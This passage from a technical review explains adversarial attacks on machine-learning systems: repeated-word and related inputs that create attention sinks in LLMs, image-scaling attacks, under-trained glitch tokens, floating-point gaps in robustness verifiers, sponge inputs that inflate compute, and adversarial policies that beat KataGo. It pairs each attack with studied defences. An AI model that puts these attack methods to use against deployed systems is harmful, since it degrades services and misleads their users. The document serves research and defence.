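where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $v_j$ is the value vector, which holds the information that token $j$ supplies. For the opening token, $\alpha_{1,1}=1$ and the output is just $v_1$. Later tokens in normal text receive a mixture of different value vectors.

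Repetition removes this difference. If every token so far is "poem", all the value vectors in the first layer are the same, so their weighted average is that same vector whatever the weights are. Information about position doesn't help, because it changes the weights but not the value vectors.

A real prompt usually has other text before the repeated word. If there are four other tokens and a head spreads its attention evenly, those tokens supply half of the head's output after four repetitions and 0.4% after 996. Yona and colleagues prove a general version for heads that don't attend evenly. As the number of repetitions $n$ grows, the difference between the last repeated token's representation and that of the same token on its own shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by $n$. They also show that the difference goes to zero in a model with any fixed number of layers.

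The sink neurons then respond to the repeated tokens as they would to an opening token. To check this, the researchers found the neurons that contributed most to the hidden state of the marker at the start of a text and set their activations to zero. The hidden states of both the start marker and the repeated tokens became much smaller, so the same neurons were responsible for the large values in both cases. Similar neurons appeared in LLaMA-1, Llama 3 and Mistral, although the number of repetitions needed to produce a sink ranged from 450 to 4,000.

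#### Predicting inputs without repetition

A filter that blocks long repetitions would stop the known inputs but leave the mechanism unchanged. Yona and colleagues therefore looked for other inputs that might trigger it. In LLaMA-2, they found that a single attention head in the first layer was often enough to mark a token as the start of a text, and that different heads did this for different groups of tokens. They reasoned that a sequence of different tokens from one group could activate the same head without any repetition.

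In one example with two different tokens and no start marker, the hidden states had sizes of 18.4 and 16.5, far above the normal level. The first would have been large anyway because its token opened the text, so only the second tests the researchers' prediction, and it was large as they expected.

Someone guessing from the model's behaviour would have had little reason to try these inputs, so knowing the mechanism helped more here than in the duplicate-name experiment. But the researchers confirmed only the internal effect. They didn't measure how often the new inputs made the model produce unrelated text, the failure they set out to explain.

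#### Repairing one neuron

The researchers also used the mechanism to design a patch. It takes the sink neuron's activation at the second token, where there is normally no sink, and copies it to every later position. It does not change the first token, so the model keeps its normal attention sink. The patch also prevents new sinks from forming while the model writes its answer.

Yona and colleagues tested patched versions of three models on five standard benchmarks. LLaMA-2's scores changed by −0.18 to +0.97 percentage points, and the changes across all three models ranged from −1.83 to +0.97. They call the effect negligible, which is fair for LLaMA-2, but Mistral's scores fell on all five benchmarks, by 0.48 to 1.11 points. They gave examples of the patch preventing the failure, but did not report a success rate over many prompts.

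The account has other limits. Repeating some words in LLaMA-2 didn't produce a sink. The proof concerns what happens as the number of repetitions grows without limit, so it can't be used to work out how many repetitions of a particular word will produce one. The first-layer behaviour that led to the new inputs was specific to LLaMA-2. Earlier researchers had found that repetition could make a model reproduce text from its training data, and Yona and colleagues don't explain how a sink would cause that.

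### What makes the first position special

Yona and colleagues inferred that the first layer recognises an opening token because that token can attend only to itself. In September 2026, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues tested this directly in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* by comparing three possible causes of the sink: the special marker that many models put at the start of a text, the model's encoding of the first position, and the fact that the first token must give all its attention to itself.

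The measure of a sink was the share of heads, across all layers, that gave a position more than 30% of their attention on average. Moving the start marker to the 16th position created a sink there. In the two Llama models tested, however, the first position remained a strong sink even with an ordinary token in it, so the marker can't be the only cause.

Next, the researchers removed the marker and, when other tokens attended to the first token, gave it the position code of a randomly chosen later token. The sink score didn't fall by more than 2.4 percentage points in any of five models. The position code is therefore probably not the main cause, although they changed it in only one of the places where the model uses it.

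Forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself had a much larger effect. The table shows the share of heads for which that token was a sink before and after the change.

| Model | Normal attention | Attention only to itself |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Changing attention in only three early layers produced at least 90% of the full effect in every model. This supports the view that the early layers mark the token and later layers respond to the mark.

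Kiya and colleagues then used repeated words to test whether the very large activations come from a token attending only to itself or from the unmixed value vector that results. A token also gets an unmixed value vector when it attends to many identical tokens. In Llama 3.2, a sequence of one repeated word produced very large activations at every position, even though each token spread its attention over the others. The unmixed value therefore seems to matter more than whether a token attends only to itself. No single position became a sink, presumably because every position looked like the start of the text.

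Putting one different word near the beginning restored the contrast. The large activations appeared only before that word, where the value vectors were still unmixed, and attention concentrated on those early positions. Llama 2 and Qwen2 behaved the same way. The effect was weaker in Mistral and almost absent in Pythia, and in both it depended on which words the researchers chose. They suggest that the similarity between the two words' value vectors might explain this, but they haven't tested it. For these two models, researchers who know the mechanism still can't predict which repeated words will trigger it.

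## Can an attack aim at preprocessing, arithmetic or running cost?

An attacker can exploit faults in the code around a trained network, which shrinks pictures, splits text into tokens and carries out the network's arithmetic on hardware. Programmers wrote this code and anyone with the source can read it, whereas researchers have to work out the network's behavior by experiment, and their explanations are usually incomplete. An attacker who finds a fault in the code can often calculate an input's effect in advance, and a programmer can often repair the fault exactly.

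### Pictures that change when a program shrinks them

Most image classifiers accept pictures of only one size. VGG19, a standard classifier, needs 224 by 224 pixels, so a program has to shrink almost every photograph first. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed that this step can turn one picture into another. They made a 672 by 224 pixel picture that looked like a sheep. When Caffe, a neural network library, resized it to 224 by 224, it looked like a wolf. The classifier labelled it "white wolf", which was correct for the picture it received, so a perfect classifier would have given the same label.

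A single row of pixels shows how this works. Suppose the row has 12 pixels, all with a brightness of 0.8, and the program keeps every fourth pixel and discards the rest. The shrunken row should be 0.8, 0.8, 0.8. An attacker who wants it to be 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 puts those values in pixels 4, 8 and 12 and leaves the other nine alone:

$$0.8,\;0.8,\;0.8,\;\mathbf{0.1},\;0.8,\;0.8,\;0.8,\;\mathbf{0.5},\;0.8,\;0.8,\;0.8,\;\mathbf{0.9}\;\longrightarrow\;0.1,\;0.5,\;0.9.$$

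In a full picture, the program keeps one pixel in four in each direction, or one in sixteen overall, so the attacker can choose the entire shrunken picture by changing about 6% of the original pixels.

Keeping single pixels is called nearest-neighbour scaling. Other methods take a weighted average of a few neighbouring pixels, so the attacker has to solve a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_\Delta\;\|\Delta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\operatorname{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

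$S$ is the original picture, $T$ is the small picture the attacker wants the classifier to receive, and $\Delta$ is the change to $S$. Here $\varepsilon$ limits the error in the shrunken picture, not the size of the change. Scaling consists of fixed weighted sums, so a standard solver can find $\Delta$ without gradients from the network. The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final size, but nothing about the classifier. The attack worked against the default scaling methods of all three libraries that Xiao and colleagues tested.

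#### Why some scaling methods are safer

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the fault to two numbers. The scaling ratio $\beta$ is the length of the original picture's side divided by that of the shrunken one. The kernel width $\sigma$ is the number of neighbouring pixels, along each side, that contribute to a new pixel. If both are the same in each direction, the share of the original's pixels that affect the result is at most

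$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}.$$

At a ratio of 4, a kernel of width 1 uses one sixteenth of the pixels, a kernel of width 2 uses a quarter, and a kernel of width 4 can use all of them. In the researchers' demonstration at this ratio, a hidden cat was invisible with the narrowest kernel and visible with the other two. An attacker usually can't change the kernel, but can raise the ratio by starting with a larger picture.

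The researchers then attacked 600 ImageNet photographs, trying to turn each into a randomly chosen picture of another class. They tested nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in three imaging libraries, OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow. The intended class was among VGG19's top five predictions every time, except with Pillow's bilinear method, where the success rate was 87%.

In a test with 36 people, most attacked pictures went undetected with OpenCV and TensorFlow once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, people always noticed the hidden picture. Pillow widens the kernel for these methods as the ratio grows, so the attacker has to change far more of the original.

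#### Two repairs

Area scaling replaces each block of pixels with its average, so every pixel counts equally. In the row above, the shrunken values would be 0.625, 0.725 and 0.825. To lower the first to 0.1, the attacker would have to darken all four pixels in the block, because setting three to 0 still leaves an average of 0.2. Quiring and colleagues designed attacks for area scaling. The attacks always produced the intended class, but they typically changed about half of the pixels, and the hidden picture was visible every time.

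Area scaling can still leave traces of the attack, such as the 0.625 in place of 0.8, and these can cause a wrong answer. The researchers' other repair removes the traces before scaling by replacing each pixel that the scaling method will use with the median of nearby pixels that it won't use. In the example, those nearby pixels are all 0.8, so the shrunken row is 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 again.

With this filter, VGG19 recovered its original prediction on at least 99.6% of attacked pictures and kept its prediction on about 99% of unmodified ones. An attacker who knew about the filter had to change around 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood to get past it, and changing even 20% left clear marks. The filter ran almost ten times as fast as the classifier.

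Few defences against adversarial examples work this well. Quiring and colleagues attribute the success of their repairs to the simple, well-defined structure of scaling. That structure let them list exactly which pixels matter, which nobody can do for a trained network.

A system can also check for scaling attacks and reject suspicious pictures. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) reliably detected attacks that replaced the whole picture, even when the attacker knew about the detector.

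### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

Text also goes through preprocessing, in which a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, usually by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with very small pieces and repeatedly joins neighbouring ones, following a fixed list of merge rules. Developers derive these rules from the pairs that occur most often in a sample of text.

Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, using a smaller dataset. A string that is common in that dataset may be almost absent from the text later used to train the model. The string then has its own token, but training rarely adjusts that token's embedding to reflect its meaning. Unlike the repeated-word failure, this fault lies in individual vocabulary entries. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp".

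In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found several ways such tokens arise. The tokenizer data for StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, is public, so they could trace some of its odd tokens to their source. Several long ones came from one document that illustrated the maximum length of variable names in Java. Merging also leaves behind fragments such as "TheNitrome" in GPT-2's vocabulary, a step towards the longer token "TheNitromeFan".

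#### Detecting them from the weights

Many models have separate embeddings for reading tokens and for predicting them. Training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. Many developers use weight decay, which reduces weights slightly at each step, so an unused embedding shrinks towards zero. If decay removes 0.01% of it per step, less than 1% is left after 50,000 steps. Land and Bartolo therefore looked for unusually short input embeddings.

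Other models use one set of embeddings for both purposes. These change at every step, because training lowers the score of every token that was not the correct next one. Tokens that are never correct all move in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, giving a reference vector $u$, and scored each token $i$ by

$$1-\frac{E_i\cdot u}{\|E_i\|\,\|u\|},$$

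where $E_i$ is the token's embedding. A score near 0 means that it points in almost the same direction as the unused ones.

They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its tokens, and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. On OLMo v1.7, whose training data is available, the scores closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training. Testing the top 2% confirmed 175 tokens and testing nearly the whole vocabulary confirmed 191, so the scores based on the weights had identified most of them.

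Comparisons between models that share a tokenizer fit the idea that the fault comes from a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 faulty tokens in GPT-2 XL but 200 in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer with different training data. GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokenizer from the model's own training data, and the model had only 10. OLMo uses that tokenizer with other data and had more than 170. The models also differ in other ways that could affect these counts.

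#### Later counts

Land and Bartolo found that typically 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary was severely under-trained. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, applied a similar test to gpt-oss, a model with public weights. About 936 of its roughly 200,000 tokens had embeddings with very small norms. Apart from one odd byte sequence, these were reserved tokens or single bytes, which ordinary text rarely or never contains.

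Many stranger tokens, including phrases from Chinese spam sites, had unusually long embeddings, so a search for short ones would miss them. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word for "people". One reader objected that short embeddings don't prove a lack of training unless one knows how OpenAI applied weight decay. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that their method has the same limit.

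*GlitchMiner* (Wu, 2026) avoids this problem by searching for tokens that make the model most uncertain about what comes next. In tests on ten models, it detected faulty tokens more accurately than earlier methods.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader definition, calling a token faulty if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By that standard, between 11.9% and 19.5% of the vocabulary was faulty in each of ten models. Llama 3.1 8B had 22,026 faulty tokens, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Most of the difference probably comes from the number of tokens tested and from the definition, since a model can know what a word means and still miscount its letters.

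#### Repairing the split

Deleting the merge rule that creates a faulty token makes the tokenizer leave the text in smaller pieces, but it can also break normal tokens, because merge rules depend on one another. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, the tokenizer needs the faulty token "rastructure" to build the normal token "Infrastructure". When Tang and colleagues tried deleting such rules in Llama 3.1 8B, they fixed 36.8% of the faulty tokens but broke 9.7% of the normal ones, and the overall share of faulty tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%.

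Their own method replaces each faulty token in the tokenizer's output with other tokens that spell the same string, without changing the rules. To choose the replacement, it ranks the possible splits, tests up to eight of them on the model, and keeps the best one only if it passes a separate set of tests.

This repaired 85.1% of faulty tokens on average. It has no effect on text without the listed tokens, so it cannot break normal tokens the way deleting rules did. About 5% of the faulty tokens in Qwen3.8-27B had no alternative split. Developers have to rebuild the list whenever they change the model's weights.

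This repair is less complete than the one for image scaling because only part of the fault is in the code. A programmer can control exactly how the text is split, but whether the new split works depends on what the model has learned about the replacement tokens. Land and Bartolo recommend preventing the problem by building the tokenizer from text that resembles the model's training data and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run.

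### Proofs that ignore rounding

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input within a perturbation budget can change a network's answer. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that some of these proofs don't hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because many verifiers don't accurately account for floating-point arithmetic. In this arithmetic, a computer stores each number with limited precision and rounds after every operation.

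The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. A computer using it therefore calculates

$$(100{,}000{,}000+1)-100{,}000{,}000=0,$$

because it rounds the sum in brackets back to 100 million. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1, the correct answer. A neural network adds up long lists of products, and different software or hardware may add them in different orders. The same network can then produce slightly different logits for the same input.

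These differences matter when two labels are nearly tied. Suppose the exact logits for an altered picture are 2.0000001 for "dog" and 2.0000000 for "wolf". In exact arithmetic, "dog" wins and the proof holds. But the nearest 32-bit floating-point number to both logits is 2, so the running program has a tie. A little more rounding in an earlier layer could then make it choose "wolf", even if the proof's logic is correct.

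Jia and Rinard attacked two kinds of verifier. A complete verifier should always either prove that the network is robust or find a counterexample. They developed an efficient search for inputs that contradict such a verifier's claims about an already trained network. An incomplete verifier may leave some cases undecided. To make one give a wrong result, they designed the network's architecture and weights themselves. Rounding is therefore also a concern for anyone who relies on a proof about a network that somebody else built.

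Rounding also contributed to the failure of defensive distillation, where it turned gradients into zeros and so made wrong answers harder for an attacker to find. In a verified network, however, rounding can create wrong answers that the proof was supposed to rule out.

According to Jia and Rinard, a reliable verifier has to model every floating-point calculation accurately or conservatively, including its own. One conservative approach is to calculate a number $e$ such that rounding can never move any logit by more than $e$. Rounding could lower the correct label's logit by $e$ and raise a rival's by $e$, so the verifier should require

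$$Z_y(x')-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i(x')>2e$$

for every permitted input $x'$, where $y$ is the correct label. If $e$ is 0.00001, the correct label must lead by more than 0.00002. The verifier will then refuse to certify some networks that are robust, but rounding can no longer invalidate a proof that it accepts. The repair makes the proof reliable without making the network itself any harder to attack.

### Inputs that cost too much to process

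Sponge examples, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2020, are inputs that make a model use as much energy or time as possible. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes them as leaving the predicted class unchanged. They aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the model's answer can still be right. The attacker instead does harm by raising bills and slowing the service for everyone else.

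An attack can increase the time or energy a model uses only if these depend on the input. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains, in its summary of Shumailov and colleagues' work, that two inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time and energy to process.

#### Where the extra cost comes from

An image classifier's energy use can depend on how many of its activations are zero. Many networks set a neuron's activation to zero when its weighted sum is negative. Multiplying by zero contributes nothing, so some hardware saves energy by skipping those multiplications. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes how sponge images increase the number of non-zero activations and undo the savings.

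Suppose a layer needs 100 multiplications and the hardware can skip 60 of them for an ordinary image, leaving 40. If it can skip only 30 for a sponge image, it has to do 70, which is 75% more. The total can never exceed 100, so the operator can calculate beforehand that the increase is at most 150%.

Language models give attackers more opportunities because the amount of computation depends on how many tokens the models read and write. Two texts with the same number of characters may contain very different numbers of tokens. In standard attention, the model compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the number of tokens requires about four times as many comparisons. Some inputs also lead to much longer answers. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* reports that Shumailov and colleagues increased energy use and delay by roughly 30 times on language-processing models whose weights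 they could use.

The amount of computation also varies in reasoning models, because they write out intermediate steps before answering and the number of steps depends on the question. An input that prompts unnecessary steps can therefore increase the computation even if the final answer stays the same.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, so the amount of arithmetic per token usually stays about the same. But if too many tokens go to one expert, other hardware has to wait for the hardware running that expert. An input that overloads one expert could therefore cause a delay without making the model do much more arithmetic.

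Under-trained tokens can also make a model more expensive to run. Land and Bartolo found that these tokens made some of OpenAI's older models repeat themselves. If the repetition continues until the answer reaches its length limit, the model does as much computation as the limit allows.

#### What the attacker has to spend

Finding a sponge example can itself take a lot of computation. According to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), attackers without access to the weights usually rely on genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter a pool of inputs and keep those that take the most time or energy to process. Each test takes longer as the inputs get better at slowing the model down. Attackers with access to the weights can use gradients, which are more efficient, but the energy needed per step still rises during the search.

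A better understanding of how an attack works can reduce the computing time needed to search for adversarial inputs. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* studied how uniform surfaces in a picture affect the number of non-zero activations. This led to simpler attacks that worked about as well as the earlier ones and took a fraction of the computing time.

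#### Limiting the damage

The simplest defense is a cap on the time, energy or number of tokens that one request can use. The operator can enforce it exactly, whatever the model has learned. But the cap has to be high enough to allow legitimate requests that need a lot of computation. If an ordinary answer takes 500 tokens and the cap is 10,000, an attacker can still make the model write 20 times as much as usual.

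For hardware that skips zeros, the operator could remove the weakness by doing every multiplication, including those by zero. All pictures would then need the same number of multiplications, but ordinary ones would lose the savings in computation that the hardware was built to provide. Unlike the repairs for image scaling, this fix gives up most of the benefit of the step it protects.

Neither repair deals with the cause if the attacker has tampered with training. In sponge poisoning, the attacker corrupts part of the training data so that the network learns to produce more activity than it needs. Ordinary inputs then take more computation too, so a strict cap would also block normal users.

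## How do weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs?

In the attacks so far, the attacker wrote the model's input directly. In a board game, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the program under attack makes half of the moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can still defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The program that beat KataGo loses to human amateurs, even though KataGo plays far better than the best humans.

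### Groups, liberties and tree search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of the board has four. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. Players call a group dead if its owner can no longer prevent its capture. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

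KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the network estimates the chance of winning, called the value, and gives each legal move a probability, called the policy. The search builds a tree of positions that could follow. On each visit, it walks down the tree and adds a position at the end. When it is KataGo's turn in the tree, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest

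$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n(c)}.$$

$\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined after move $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for that move, and $n(c)$ is the number of positions examined after it. $N$ is the number of positions examined from the current position onwards, including the current one, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $N=101$. Move A has an average value of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 95 examined positions, so it scores about 0.65. Move B has an average value of 0.4, a probability of 0.3 and only 5 examined positions, so it scores 0.90 and the search explores B next. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the move that is worst for KataGo. When the search ends, KataGo favours the move it examined most.

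Search can correct the network's mistakes only by reaching positions that the network judges correctly. Suppose a group is doomed to be captured in eight moves, but the network rates it as safe until just before the capture. The search then has to follow the right line for about eight moves before its average evaluations change.

### Training an opponent against one program

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained their program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

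They also changed the adversary's search. An ordinary search assumes the opponent will reply well, so it discards any trap a good player would see. The adversary's search instead runs KataGo's network at each of KataGo's turns in the search tree and samples a reply from the network's move probabilities, so it rates highly the traps that the network tends to miss. This requires grey-box access, because the attacker must be able to run the network.

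The adversary started with random weights and would have lost nearly every game against KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early version of KataGo. As the adversary's win rate rose, they moved to later versions and then gave KataGo more search.

The first adversary tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing when the adversary was ahead under the automatic scoring rules, then passed as well and won. This worked in 99.9% of games. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. They trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it learned a different method, the cyclic attack. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

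The search for an attack was generic, because the adversary was trained only to win and Wang and colleagues didn't know about the weakness beforehand. In games sampled after about 220 million training steps, the adversary was capturing large groups short of liberties, but it almost never beat a KataGo that used 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, it mostly attacked groups that formed a closed loop. It didn't begin to set traps deep enough to defeat search consistently until near 500 million steps.

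### How the cyclic trap works

In one typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group, which a good player would consider dead, in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounded the group with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside, while KataGo played elsewhere. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move until the adversary played move 189, which made the capture unavoidable. When a ring like this loses its last liberty, all of its stones come off the board at once, which is usually enough to decide the game.

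Even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move. But in these games KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games against KataGo with one million visits and 72% of 50 with ten million. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it a billion visits to find the last winning move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

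More search helps against shallower traps. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions that it had misplayed at 1,600 visits against an older version of the adversary. The final adversary had trained against deeper search and set deeper traps. Against it, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 against the older version.

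The adversary otherwise plays Go poorly. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked at about the level of a novice. This is good evidence that it beats KataGo by exploiting a particular fault, since a program that was simply stronger than KataGo would also beat amateurs.

### People can use it, and other programs share it

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional player almost unbeatable. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong program, at 100,000 visits.

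Other players used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Golaxy. A person who understands the trap can adapt it to a different opponent, but the trained adversary transferred much less well. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably because its search still modeled KataGo's replies.

Pelrine knew about the fault and planned each game around it, so his games targeted a known weakness in a way that the original training did not. Most of the later adversaries also started from the cyclic adversary.

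### What changes inside the network

To isolate the fault, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of one stone broke the ring. This didn't affect which groups were safe, how many liberties they had or what the best next move was, and it changed the score by at most one point. But many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. These pairs are the closest thing in Go to an ordinary adversarial example.

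The researchers then looked at the network's activations for such pairs. In layer 26, two or three channels (each a map with one activation per point on the board) differed sharply between the intact and the broken ring. These channels also differed between KataGo before and after it trained on cyclic positions. Moving another stone when the ring was already broken had no such effect on them. The channels respond to rings, but the researchers didn't alter them to see whether KataGo would then play correctly. Other differences between the two versions of KataGo began in earlier layers, so the error may start before layer 26.

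David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network may count the same liberty more than once when a group forms a ring. The network passes information about a group from point to point, so around a ring, information about a liberty could return to where it started and be counted as a new liberty. A ring with three liberties might then look as safe as a group with many more. KataGo's network already receives liberty counts as input, so if Wu is right, the mistake must come later, when the network estimates how safe the group is.

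### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: extra training on cyclic positions, which KataGo's developers had already begun; repeated rounds of attack and defence; and a different kind of network. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, as researchers had done with the image defences that fell to adaptive attacks. The table shows how often these adversaries won at different amounts of search by KataGo or, in the last row, by the new network. A dash marks a combination not listed here.

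| Program under attack | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | From the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% |

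#### Training on the trap

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. Wu picked these positions by hand and added contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more kinds of ring.

The defence cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the defended program, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and its win rate rose to 92%. The new attack was only a slight variation on the old one.

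After Wu added positions from two of the team's newer attacks to KataGo's training, the cyclic attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the other's fell from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. Within months, the researchers had developed another cyclic adversary, which got KataGo to form a larger, elongated ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

#### The gift attack

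The other attack didn't involve a ring. To encourage variety, the researchers had started its training from an early version of the original adversary that hadn't yet settled on the cyclic method.

*Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains how this "gift attack" works. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones. In many such exchanges, KataGo could immediately capture one stone in return, but here that would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the superko rule forbids. The adversary uses the delay to take a key point and rescue a group that had been dead.

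KataGo had trained under the superko rule, and its input marks every move the rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues say the gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule.

More search protects KataGo much better against the gift attack than against the cyclic attack, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply beyond about 1,000 visits. Pelrine won with the gift attack when KataGo used no search, but failed when it used 256 and 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the damage always appears a small, fixed number of moves after the gift, so a moderately deep search will find it. In a cyclic attack, the capture can come almost any number of moves after the decisive mistake.

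#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, repeating this cycle nine times. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. The final version was slightly weaker than the original at normal Go but still far above human level.

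The adversary from the ninth round still won 42% of games against this version at 65,536 visits. A new adversary that had never played against the intermediate versions used less than 5% of the defended program's computing power to learn to win 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had made KataGo harder to beat, at least for attackers with limited computing power.

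This new adversary also started from the early, non-cyclic version, but it developed a cyclic attack. Generic training therefore found the same kind of weakness again, even after the program had been trained for nine rounds to avoid it.

Over nine rounds, training the adversary to attack KataGo took about 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to defend itself. A defender can quickly fix a known attack but needs a long search to find the next one.

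#### Replacing the convolutional network

All of the vulnerable programs with published designs used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. The designs of Golaxy and FineArt are unpublished but probably similar. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a reader suspected that convolution was the cause. Wu had a related idea, that such networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for larger groups.

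To test this, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, whose attention can connect distant parts of the board within one layer. They trained it only on games against itself, so it couldn't inherit the fault from a convolutional program's games. With 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

A fine-tuned cyclic adversary beat the transformer in 78% of games at that setting. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack, and found this easier than any of his attacks on the December 2023 version of KataGo.

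The transformer made the same mistake on small boards, which suggests that the problem was not just that its 16 layers were too few to take in a large ring. In one 11 by 11 position that Black should win, its average estimate of White's chance of winning was 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

### Which explanation fits best?

The transformer result shows that a program can have this fault without convolution, but the type of network may still affect how severe it is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a purely convolutional network with one of the same depth that alternated convolution and attention. On 24 recorded games by the cyclic adversary, the measured probability of a successful attack was 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for the mixed one.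 An adversary trained against the mixed network might do better, since new adversaries beat KataGo after it had learned to resist the original one.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, misjudging one rarely loses the game, so training does little to correct the error. *Beyond the Board* also mentions the strategic dynamics of Go as a possible cause.

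Self-play can't be the whole explanation, however. Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play games. A shortage of examples in which a ring's safety decides the game would explain both results, although nobody has tested this by changing only how often such positions appear in training.

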